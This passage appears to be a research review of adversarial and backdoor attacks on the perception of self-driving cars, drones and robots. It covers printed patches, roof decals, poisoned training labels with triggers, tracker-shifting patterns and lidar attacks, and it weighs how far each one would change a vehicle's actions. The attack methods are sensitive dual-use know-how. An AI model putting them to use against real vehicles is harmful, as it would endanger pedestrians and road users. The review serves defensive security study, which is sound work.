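The attack's short range is a greater weakness. The test that Suryanto and colleagues call a physical simulation also took place in CARLA, without a printed patch. DDRNet began to mislabel the cover only when the simulated car was 2.2 metres away, and the success rate peaked at 75%. Even at 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers that distance in about a quarter of a second. At 20 images a second, the false obstacle would appear in about five images, and software that waits for confirmation over several frames might not react in time. The team had computed the patch for distances between 1.8 and 2.6 metres.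 A version for longer distances might work earlier, though the cover would then look smaller and flatter.

### Patches rarely work on another network

Each of these patches is specific to the network it was made for. Shekhar and colleagues tested seven networks, three of which were different sizes of the same design, PIDNet. The patch made for the medium-sized version lowered that network's mIoU from 0.86 to 0.73 but hardly affected the small and large ones. In all 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, the network's mIoU was at most 0.0023 lower than with a random patch.

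Some of the patches had little effect to transfer. The ICNet patch, for example, lowered ICNet's own mIoU only from 0.66 to 0.62. But the two strongest patches, for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer, did not transfer either. The SegFormer patch covered less than 2% of the image and cut SegFormer's mIoU from 0.81 to 0.45.

Whole-image noise transfers better than patches do, as the SegTrans results show, but computing patches on fragments of the image might help them transfer too. *OmniPatch* aims to make patches that transfer, but until such patches work when printed, an attacker needs the weights of the network in the car or something very close to them. The attacker may also have to start again when a software update changes the network, although Shekhar and colleagues did not test retrained copies of the same network.

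Their patches are also less like a real poster than their use of EOT suggests. They rescaled, cropped and flipped the photographs but then pasted in the patch unchanged, always at 200 by 200 pixels. They argue that an attack should work in its standard form whatever the camera does to the scene. However, a real camera changes the patch along with the scene, so the results show that the patch works on new photographs but not that it would still work at a different distance or in different light.

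### Ordinary objects as triggers

A backdoor attacker tampers with the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did, to create a weakness rather than find one in the finished network. A chosen mark or object, the trigger, later activates this weakness. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate such an attack on segmentation.

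In one version of the attack, the trigger was a wall. In every training image that contained both a wall and a person, nearly 20% of the total, the researchers changed the label of all person pixels to "palm" without altering the image itself. The three networks trained on this data labelled between 72% and 76% of person pixels as palm when a wall was in the picture. On clean test images, their mIoU fell by at most 0.6 points, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack.

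The success rate was somewhat higher, at 78% to 83%, when the trigger was a black line across the image, but an attacker on the road can't draw on the camera's image. Walls are already part of the scene, but they are so common that people would vanish from the label map all the time, and test drivers would soon notice. A rarer object would suit an attacker better.

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a picture of Hello Kitty, which anyone can print, as its trigger. The attack makes the segmentation model label cars as road when the trigger is elsewhere in the scene, such as on a wall or the road surface. In Cityscapes images, the trigger measured 55 by 55 pixels, or about 0.6% of the image.

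Distance is a problem here too. Lan and colleagues found that the farther the trigger was from the cars, the harder it was to mislead the network. But a backdoor attacker can train the network to overcome this. Lan and colleagues did so in two ways:

- They placed the trigger right beside the cars in the poisoned training images, so that the network could easily learn the connection.
- For triggers farther away, they gave some randomly chosen pixels the label of another class in the same image. A tree pixel might become road, for instance. The network can't predict such a label from the pixel's surroundings, and its best guess depends on which classes the whole picture contains. It therefore learns to use more distant information, which also gives a distant trigger more influence.

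They report that the attack works with both near and far triggers. If so, a poster too small and far away to work as an ordinary patch could still trigger the attack.

In a newer method by Mao and colleagues, described in *ConSeg* (2025), the attacker can choose during the attack which objects to have mislabelled and puts the trigger on them. *ConSeg* itself uses triggers that fit naturally into the scene. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that Li's method had low success rates and produced labels that did not suit their surroundings. Later work tried to fix both weaknesses.

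The table compares the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | Before the attack | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Poster with an EOT patch | The network's weights and photographs of similar streets | Space for a large, conspicuous print |
| Scene-specific billboard | The weights, the camera's geometry and a digital model of the place | That particular billboard |
| Manhole cover | The weights and sample images with depth data | A spot in the lane |
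| Backdoor | A way to alter part of the training data, but no knowledge of the network | An ordinary object or a small print |

A backdoor attack requires the least work on the road but the most preparation, because the attacker has to tamper with the training data before the manufacturer trains the network. Li et al. and Lan et al. both consider this realistic, since developers often use data from outside companies or the internet. An employee of an image-labeling firm would be well placed to plant a backdoor.

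The manufacturer may find the altered labels by comparing a random sample of images with their labels. If 20% of the images are poisoned, as in Li's test, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If 1% are poisoned, the chance falls to 18%.

Li and colleagues also argue that some known defences would be too slow for segmentation, because these defences must search for a possible trigger for every pair of original and target classes. The 19 classes of Cityscapes form only 342 such pairs, so a manufacturer with enough computing power might still find the search worthwhile.

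## Attacks on drones and ground robots

Developers of drones and field robots have far fewer labelled images to train on than developers of automated cars. Cityscapes photographs are all taken from the height of a car, whereas a drone's camera records roofs and a field robot's records mud and branches. *UAVid* (2018), a collection of slanted drone views of city streets, has 300 labelled images and eight classes, compared with 5,000 carefully labelled images in Cityscapes. The landing system in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) relies on a network trained on those 300 images. Developers with so little data usually adapt a public model, which an attacker can also download.

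The label map may also influence a robot more directly than a car. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) converts a drone's label map into six risk levels, which the drone can use to choose a landing zone. Off-road software commonly gives each class a fixed score for how easily the vehicle can cross it, according to *RoadRunner* (2024). A pond that the network mislabels as grass would therefore get the score for grass.

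### Decals that hide a vehicle from above

The most detailed test of a printed attack on aerial segmentation is in a preprint by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (September 2026), *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They computed decals for vehicle roofs that were meant to hide the vehicle from a drone camera almost directly overhead. They used the same averaging over random conditions as the road poster attacks, but built three physical limits into the computation.

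The first limit on the decal is how accurately the printer reproduces its colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then restricted the decal to a small palette of colours that this printer had produced.

The second limit is the roof, since a decal has to lie on one flat panel and so can't bridge the gap between a truck's cab and its cargo bed. The main decals were squares 2 metres wide.

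The third limit is the detail that a camera can pick up from the air. The number of decal dots that fall within the width of one image pixel is

ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of dots across the decal, s is its width and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. With 256 dots, a 2-metre decal and 5.6 centimetres per pixel, ρ is about 7. The camera blends those dots into one colour, so the program blurred the decal accordingly before each step.

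The decal also had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. Together these requirements reduced the number of values the optimiser could set from 196,608 to 1,386, and they made the attack much less effective. With smaller decals, 1.2 metres wide, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% with none of the requirements to 0.1% with all of them.

### Results against same-sized controls

The team tested the decals in a simulated city, on 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups that had not been used to compute the decals. The attacker knew the weights of SegFormer-B0 and of RetinaNet, an object detector, but not those of the other models, so the decals had to transfer to them. An attack on a segmentation network counted as a success if the network outlined the vehicle reasonably well without the decal but not with it.

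Any large sticker covers part of the roof, so some vehicles may disappear whatever is printed on it. Shrestha and colleagues therefore repeated every test with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size and subtracted the marking's success rate to get what they call the net success. The table shows one run with the printer's colours, and its last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Ordinary marking | Computed decal | Net, in points |
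|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 76.8% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 19.3% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 32.6% | 43.3% | 10.6 |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 3.4% | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.5 |

DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the vehicles even without the decal, so its result is less alarming than it looks. SegFormer-B2 found more than 85% of them and missed hardly any more when the decal was present. For the detectors, between half and nine tenths of the attack's apparent success came from the mere presence of a sticker. CLIPSeg, which segments whatever the user names in words, missed about a third of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried the ordinary marking.

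Even a control sticker of the right size can make an attack look more effective than it is. A plain grey square hid 8.2% of the vehicles from SegFormer-B0, whereas the cargo marking hid 0.1%, probably because it looks like part of a truck. The computed decal's advantage is 12.7 percentage points over the cargo marking but only 4.5 over the grey square. Stickers often helped the network segment the box truck. The network tended to miss much of the truck's featureless roof, and a grey square improved the predicted outline in 96% of the views.

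### The effect of printable colours

Researchers usually assume that a printer's limited colours weaken a patch. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues compared decals that used the printer's colours with decals that used an evenly spaced digital palette, keeping 17 other settings the same. They computed each kind three times from different random starting points.

Using the printer's colours instead of the digital palette raised net success by 12.0 points on DeepLabv3-R101, 4.1 on SegFormer-B0 and 0.5 on SegFormer-B2. On the other three networks with a fixed list of classes, the difference was too small to separate from chance. On CLIPSeg, the printer's colours lowered net success by about 12 points. The digital palette was also slightly better on two of the four detectors.

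Eleven further decals did not support the explanation that duller or fewer colours steer the optimiser towards patterns that survive the camera. Palettes as vivid as the digital one worked just as well against SegFormer-B0, and the number of colours made no consistent difference. But three palettes that differed mainly in hue, with the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and vividness, had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The choice of hues evidently matters, but the reason is unknown.

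Both kinds of decal had to obey the limits on size, detail and palette, so these results don't mean that printing helps the attacker overall. A decal with no restriction on its pixels hid 26.5% of the vehicles from SegFormer-B0, about twice as many as the printable one.

The camera's height and angle matter much more than the palette. In views from almost directly overhead, the printable decal hid 69.1% of the vehicles from SegFormer-B0 at 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it hid 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and none beyond 60 degrees. A drone that circles its target would therefore get many views in which the decal does not hide it.

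### Why per-frame patches overstate the threat

Papers on patch attacks often show a whole vehicle disappearing from the label map. Shrestha and colleagues also produced such images when they computed a new decal for each view. On 24 overhead views, printable decals made this way hid the vehicle every time and removed 26% of its pixels outside the decal. A single printable decal designed for all vehicles and views hid the vehicle in 42% of the same views and removed only 3% of its pixels outside the decal. Without the print limits, the per-view decals removed 47% of the pixels outside the decal and the single decal removed 6.5%.

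An attacker can't print a new decal for every camera frame, and the same is true of Rossolini and colleagues' street patches. The per-frame result is therefore an upper limit on what a decal of that size and position could do if the attacker knew the exact image in advance.

### The physical test

The team printed the decal at reduced size, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. A model at a tenth of the size and a tenth of the distance fills as many pixels as the real vehicle, so small models can stand in for real vehicles seen from the air.

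The test could not measure the attack on segmentation, because the segmentation network outlined the model vehicles without the decal acceptably in only 5 of the 24 photographs. The models may not have looked enough like the vehicles it had trained on. RetinaNet detected them in 23. In the 21 pairs that matched the heights in the simulation, the decal never hid the vehicle from RetinaNet.

Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove a success rate of zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a run of failures would have a 5% chance of occurring:

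p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The test therefore makes rates above 13.3% implausible for these models and conditions. It does not exclude the simulated rate of 12.1% that Shrestha and colleagues report for overhead views, because 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time at that rate.

The evidence is weaker than the bound suggests because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. If each position counted as one attempt, the bound would be about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues also don't say which model had the 12.1% rate. RetinaNet's simulated rate over all views was only about 5%, and at that rate 21 failures in 21 pairs would occur about one time in three, so the outcome is roughly what one would expect if the simulation were correct. The team estimates that about a hundred usable pairs would be needed to tell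 a rate of 12.1% from zero, and makes no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

Researchers have tested attacks on object detectors with real cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed adversarial patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs. They filmed the cars from a height of about 40 metres on a side street and from a drone at about 60 metres over a car park. The patches reduced the confidence of the detector YOLOv3 to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch on the side street, and to between 21% and 75% in the car park.

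Woo and Lee compared the printed patches with bare cars, not with control patches of the same size, so these physical scores don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the car. In their digital test, a random pattern pasted on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56.2 to 20.0, and a computed pattern cut it to 6.0, so most of the drop came from covering the roof. Strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence most in the digital test, but when printed they were less effective than the roof patch. In *EVD4UAV* (2024), three attack methods against three detectors also did not stay effective as the drone's altitude changed.

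### Choosing a place to land

No published study appears to have tested an attack on a network that segments possible landing sites. The closest experiment used an image classifier, which does not produce a label map. In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used a drone to collect more than 5,000 images of landing pads, and gave 30% of the training images a small chessboard pattern and false labels. The trained network correctly classified 96.4% of clean images but only 73.3% of images with the pattern. The experiment did not include landing a drone under attack.

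Digital noise can ruin the label maps that segmentation networks produce from aerial images. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) computed noise using an FCN-8s network and found that it transferred to other networks. On one dataset, the noise caused SegNet to label most pixels as low vegetation. A drone looking for a soft, open place to land might accept an area mislabelled in this way.

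Some landing systems already include a second check because the label map may be wrong. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, a monitor checks each zone that the network proposes before the drone descends. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026), a DeepLabV3+ network proposes sites and a model that can interpret images and text examines them more closely. An attacker who wants the drone to land on a road would have to fool both stages. Preventing a landing may be easier, because the second stage examines only the sites that the first one proposes and can't recover a safe field that the network has labelled as dangerous.

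### Driving off-road and indoors

At least one study has directly tested attacks on off-road segmentation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) combined two collections of forest and trail photographs into a set of 1,442 images with ten classes. They trained U-Net and LinkNet and attacked them with PGD noise. Both networks scored an IoU of 0.69 on clean validation images. On attacked test images, U-Net scored 0.39 and LinkNet 0.58.

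These drops are small compared with those on Cityscapes, where PGD reduced a PSPNet's mIoU to below 1%. A weaker attack probably explains the difference, since small training sets give no obvious protection. The drops are approximate because the clean and attacked scores come from different images.

Deoli and colleagues intended their work for the Unimog U5023, an off-road truck. Earlier research on that truck used segmentation to identify the surface ahead and estimate how much the wheels would slip, then compared the result with the surface recorded on a digital map. A wrong label could therefore affect traction as well as steering. Deoli and colleagues did not drive the truck under attack, and they added the noise only to image files.

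As early as 2020, *Domain Adaptation for Outdoor Robot Traversability Estimation from RGB data* warned that simple visual distractors might make robots near people behave dangerously, but it left the problem to future work. For indoor robots, *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models* (2024) studies attacks on networks that separate open floor from everything else. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes an attack detector for robots but tests it only on images.

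### Grasping and Segment Anything models

*AdvGrasp* (2025) describes research on attacks against robotic grasping as still relatively limited. Its own attack targets the physics of the grasp, meaning whether the gripper can lift the object and hold it steady. No published test appears to cover an arm that chooses its grip from a label map.

Recent experiments with robot arms mostly concern vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. The standard design described in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) has an image encoder, a language model and a part that outputs actions, but no label map. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from only the first moments of a task and kept it fixed for the rest. The patch significantly reduced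 the success rate in simulation and on real robots.

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker places a printed patch beneath the object they want to target, and can move the same patch under another object without recomputing it. The attack worked on several of the five robot control models tested, including some that the patch was not computed for. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents patches meant to let an attacker steer a drone by attacking its neural network. These attacks show that a computed pattern can disturb a robot's actions, but they do not involve segmentation, so their success rates can't be used to estimate those of an attack on a label map.

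Segment Anything models, such as SAM3, are attractive for robots because they can outline an unfamiliar object without further training. No published study seems to have tested an attack on a robot that uses one. *Robust SAM* (2025) presents image noise that disrupts features common to point and box prompts, and extends the attack to SAM 2's video segmentation. Targeting these shared features would matter for a robot because an attacker may not know where its software will place the prompt.

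Attackers could also use a tampered copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues adapted their backdoor to the original Segment Anything model and tested it on LabPics, a collection of photographs from chemistry laboratories. All three versions of the attack had high success rates. A robot maker who downloaded a tampered copy could build the backdoor into a product without handling the poisoned training data, although adapting the model to new images might weaken the backdoor.

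## When a wrong label map leads to a wrong action

A car whose network misses a pedestrian in one image may still stop for him, because it receives another image a fraction of a second later and may also have radar or lidar. The fourth premise is that later images and other sensors do not correct the error, and that it changes what the car does.

Only a system-level test can check this premise, because it runs tracking, planning and control along with the model under attack. The most realistic tests are closed-loop, meaning the car's actions determine what its camera records next.

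Most researchers test attacks on individual components rather than on the whole driving system. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences in automated driving, found system-level tests in only 16 of the 63 works it covered. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started from 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers that were highly relevant to system-level attacks. Closed-loop tests of attacks on camera segmentation are rare or nonexistent, so the evidence on whether a wrong label map leads to a wrong action comes mostly from attacks on object detectors and on networks that plan the car's path.

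### From the camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, and takes 20 images a second. It moves about 67 centimetres between images. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a) = 13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 metres

If the camera can first detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, the software has 25 metres, or about 37 images, to start braking.

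The software can first correct an error when it turns the label map into obstacles. It can ignore isolated specks and fill small holes, though this might also remove the few pixels still labeled as a pedestrian. Larger fragments should be enough to stop the car. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* similarly argues that the usual scores for detectors count a pedestrian as missed when the detected box covers only his upper body, although a car would still brake. Under the paper's stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if no detected box touches the pedestrian. By that measure, the paper's attack succeeded in at most 52% of images on unfamiliar detectors and at most 54% on unfamiliar datasets, and an image counted as a success even if only one of several pedestrians disappeared.

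A tracker then links the detections of an object from image to image, estimates its speed and predicts where it will be next. It typically starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row. Baidu's driving software Apollo requires 4 detections and 6 misses. Autoware, an open-source system, requires 3 and 5, and one research tracker deletes a track only after 40 misses. Until then, the predicted position replaces the missing detection, so a pedestrian who goes undetected for a few images remains an obstacle. With any of these settings, a false obstacle that lasts for only one or two images never starts a track. The simulated manhole cover, which would fool the network for about five images at 30 kilometres an hour, could just about start a track in Apollo before the car reached it.

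In a car with radar or lidar, sensor fusion then compares or combines the camera's results with theirs. This can reveal a solid object where the label map shows empty road. The planner predicts how each object will move and checks whether its path crosses the car's. It can disregard a false obstacle on the pavement, but it can't avoid a pedestrian who is missing from all its inputs.

The brakes can't correct an error of perception, but even late braking reduces the speed of the impact. If the car starts to brake x metres too late, it hits the pedestrian at

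v_impact = √(2ax)

For x = 5 metres and a = 6, this is about 7.7 metres a second, or 28 kilometres an hour. At 30 mph, the car covers those 5 metres in seven or eight images. Delaying detection of the pedestrian by less than half a second at the wrong moment is therefore enough to cause a serious collision, even if the car detects the pedestrian before impact.

### Twenty misses in a row

If an attack hides the pedestrian in 70% of images, and each image is an independent trial, the chance of 20 misses in a row is

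0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or about one in 1,250. At 20 images a second, this is the chance that the pedestrian stays hidden for one particular second. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, cite an even more demanding requirement from earlier research: an attack on detection alone has to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive images to have a significant effect on the car's perception.

These reassuring figures depend on the tracker. Apollo's setting deletes a track after six misses in a row, not twenty. If each image still has an independent 70% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one run of six misses within 20 images is about 54%. Starting a new track then takes four detections in a row, which has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of happening in any given four images. A tracker with these settings protects the car against occasional misses, but when misses are frequent it can make matters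 worse by discarding the few correct detections that remain.

The assumption of independence is also wrong for a printed patch. The pattern, the light and the viewing angle hardly change in a twentieth of a second, so whatever made the network fail in one image is probably still there in the next. If the network misses the pedestrian in 70% of images overall, but a miss is followed by another miss 95% of the time, the chance of 20 misses in a row is 0.7 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 26%. That is more than 300 times the earlier figure.

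Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked driving models in a simulator and checked 8 to 12 images per approach, taken half a second apart. The attack succeeded in about 75% of the images, and the longest unbroken run of successes averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 images. If successes were independent, the longest run in ten images would average only about five, so the successes seem to cluster in consecutive images.

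Dependence between images can also help the car. If a patch stops working at a certain distance, it will probably fail in every image taken at that distance, giving the car an unbroken series of correct detections.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, placed them at the roadside, and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4. They then ran four object detectors on the videos and recorded how often each detected the sign in each of nine distance bands.

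They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the simulated car should have detected the sign, the program dropped the detection at random with the measured probability. The rest of the car's software was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The best attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2, and the others ranged from 53.3% to 5.2%. None of the attacks caused a violation in the simulator.

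The 71.2% is less impressive than it looks, as the detection rates behind it show.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv2 found neither the attacked sign nor the unaltered one beyond 20 metres, yet all five distance bands in that range count as successes for the attack. By the same measure, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

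Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of violations to the distance at which the attacks worked. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and it was still tracking the sign when it had to brake. One of the attacks on YOLOv3 had an average success rate of 53.1%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. If each image had an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, six misses in a row would happen less than once in a million tries.

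The zero may understate the risk, because the simulator dropped detections independently within each distance band and so could not reproduce the long runs of misses that a real patch may cause. The result also depends on sharp braking. In a later test at 35 mph, with the car braking at only 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At that rate the car needs about 36 metres to stop, so it has to recognise the sign at a distance where the attack works well.

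The experiment tested object detection, so its violation rates don't apply to semantic segmentation. The lesson about distance probably applies to both, because any car has to recognise an obstacle while it still has room to brake.

### An attack built around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then used their explanation to improve the attacks. Earlier attackers had computed their patterns on signs of many sizes, each equally likely. But a car approaching at constant speed doesn't record all sizes equally often. If L is the real size of the sign, f the focal length of the camera and D the distance, the sign's size in the image is s = fL/D. At speed v and η images a second, the number of images per unit of size is

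F′(s) = ηfL / (vs²)

The sign appears to grow slowly when it is far away and quickly when it is near, so a camera records four times as many images per pixel of growth when the sign is 50 pixels wide as when it is 100. The team gave small, distant signs proportionally more weight.

They also left out distances that could not affect the outcome. Inside the braking distance it is too late to stop, and beyond a certain range the detector can't find even an unaltered sign. This focused the optimisation on the distances in between.

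Against YOLOv5, the success rate at 20 to 25 metres rose from 11.8% to 93.4%, and the car ran the sign in every trial at 35 mph. The average violation rate across the detectors and speeds compared rose from zero to about 70%. The first change alone raised it to about 20%, and the second alone to about 28%. The attack on YOLOv5 was much weaker at 25 mph, where the car could stop within about 10 metres. Even with a further adjustment to the pattern, the car ran the sign in only one trial out of ten.

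Even when the tracker was set to drop a track only after 40 missed detections, the car ran the sign in every test at 35 mph. This was probably because the detector hardly ever found the sign before the braking point, so there was no track to preserve.

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had an average success rate of 62.3% across all distances, compared with 71.2% for the attack that had caused no violations. A component-level average can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order. Most segmentation results have the same problem, because researchers report mIoU or the share of hidden pixels over a whole set of photographs, regardless of how far away the people in them are.

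Wang and colleagues repeated the simulation with a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt whose pattern another team had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. Collisions occurred in about 47% of runs with the original shirt and about 82% with a redesigned one. With the original shirt and the two newer detectors, no runs ended in a collision at 25 mph, but 60% and 80% did at 35 mph. The published rates don't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. Still, the results contradict the broad conclusion that attacks on detectors never affect the car.

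### Misleading the tracker

An attacker who can't hide an object for long may be able to make it appear to move. Ma and colleagues computed patches that make the detector report a car's box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the displaced box to the car's existing track and calculates a false sideways speed. The patch only needs to work for a few images, because the tracker keeps using the false speed to predict the car's position, and the error can last for dozens of images.

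Shifting a stopped car's tracked position out of the lane in this way can cause a collision, and shifting a parked car's into the lane can cause a needless stop. The tracker's memory protects a car against brief detection errors, but it also prolongs the errors these attacks cause. In simulator tests with Apollo, the attacks caused the intended collision or emergency stop 81.3% of the time on average. With a printed patch on the back of a real car, the attack on detection and tracking succeeded 77.5% of the time. The attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's settings.

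Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, achieved a similar effect with a paint pattern that covers a vehicle's body. The viewing angle changes as the victim's car drives past, and the team computed the pattern so that each new angle shifts the vehicle's detected position a little further towards the victim's lane. The average shift was 12 centimetres in the first image, 29 in the second and 52 in the third. The prediction software processed this as a car cutting in.

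Two versions of the downstream software braked hard in 55% and 62% of cases on average when the team tested the paint on scenes they had not used to compute it. Their highest figure, 87.5%, represents seven successes in eight scenes, all of which they had also used to compute the paint. The paint hardly worked on other detectors, where the shift in the third image was at most 13 centimetres.

Ju and colleagues calculated how hard the planner would brake on three-image sequences from recorded drives, rather than running a closed-loop test. The planner may also brake easily in some of these scenes. When the team removed the part of the loss function that pushes the box sideways, the shift shrank to 12 centimetres, but the planners still braked hard in 16% to 23% of cases.

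A comparable attack on segmentation would have to move a whole region of the label map and keep its shape. Chen and colleagues used digital noise to do this to regions labelled as people, and it was the hardest of their three tasks. Their experiment did not include a tracker.

### Whether a second sensor would notice

A poster that erases a pedestrian from the label map still leaves him in the lidar's measurements, because lidar measures distances rather than colours. *Talk Proposal*, a plan for testing attacks in the simulator CARLA, already noted in 2019 that an attacker has to change an object's shape as well as its colour if the car has a second kind of sensor. Wang and colleagues also expect that checking the camera against lidar would make harmful effects harder to achieve, though they don't regard it as a fundamental defence.

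How much protection this gives depends on how the car handles disagreement. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera with probability 0.7, and the lidar independently misses him with probability 0.1. If the car brakes when either sensor reports him, it fails only when both miss him:

0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

If it brakes only when both agree, it fails when at least one misses him:

1 − (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.73

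The second rule makes the car slightly less safe than the camera alone, but a false obstacle has to appear in both sensors before the car brakes for it. Manufacturers who want to avoid needless braking therefore have a reason to require this confirmation, at least in doubtful cases, but requiring it weakens the protection for pedestrians.

Lidar segmentation networks assign a class to each measured point instead of each pixel. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) attacked such networks with real objects and reported a success rate above 90% in real driving environments. They believed this was the first physical attack on lidar segmentation to be tested in the real world. Objects as simple as pieces of cardboard can be placed beside the road to make a network miss a parked vehicle or label the road surface ahead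 as vegetation.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2021) noted that this attack had been tested on only one outdoor dataset, and called for broader tests. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* later compared several attacks and networks and found that points at ground level were extremely vulnerable. This matters for driving because ground points make up the car's free path. It also found that networks that process the points directly were fairly resistant to attacks computed on other networks.

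A wrong class does less harm in lidar data than in a camera image. The camera's label map has no distances, so it doesn't show a pedestrian who is labelled as road. A lidar point labelled as vegetation still has a measured position, so software that brakes for anything solid in the lane could stop the vehicle regardless of the label. An attacker would have to make the points disappear or have them classified as ground to prevent this.

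Attacks on lidar object detectors go back further. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes 3D-printed objects whose shapes were computed to escape detection. The objects worked against Apollo's lidar software. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), physics and sensor design limit what such an attacker can do, and hidden objects are far more dangerous than false ones.

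To fool both sensors, an attacker needs an object whose shape and surface together deceive them, or a way to make one corrupted sensor outweigh the other. Researchers have tried both approaches against object detection. Ju and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Cao, Wang and colleagues on systems that combine camera and lidar, and a 2024 attack by Cheng, Choi and colleagues that corrupts only one sensor of a fusion model. They conclude that fusion reduces the danger but does not remove it. Neither attack targeted a label map, so it is uncertain how well checking segmentation against lidar would protect a car. A lidar in the car is probably still the largest obstacle for an attacker who has only a poster.

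Cars may also exchange sensor data with one another, which lets each car check its own data against more sources but also lets an attacker send false data. Bär and colleagues had suggested this route for manipulated images. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested it with lidar data in closed-loop CARLA simulations. The forged data made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be outside it. In four of ten cases, the victim's car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still driving at 22 kilometres an hour 0.1 seconds before a collision.

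### Planners without a label map

An end-to-end model may have no label map to corrupt, but an attacker can still target the camera images it uses to plan the car's path.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. GTRS-DP, for example, has 4,096 candidates. The network scores each candidate from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. None of the four planners then checks the chosen path against geometric rules. An attacker therefore only has to raise the score of a dangerous path above that of the safe one, and the two scores are often close.

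The attack's loss function rewards driving straight ahead too fast, drifting sideways and braking suddenly. With noise computed separately for each image at ε = 8, the planned path led to a collision in 26% to 51% of scenes, compared with 1% to 11% on clean images. Computing this noise took one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

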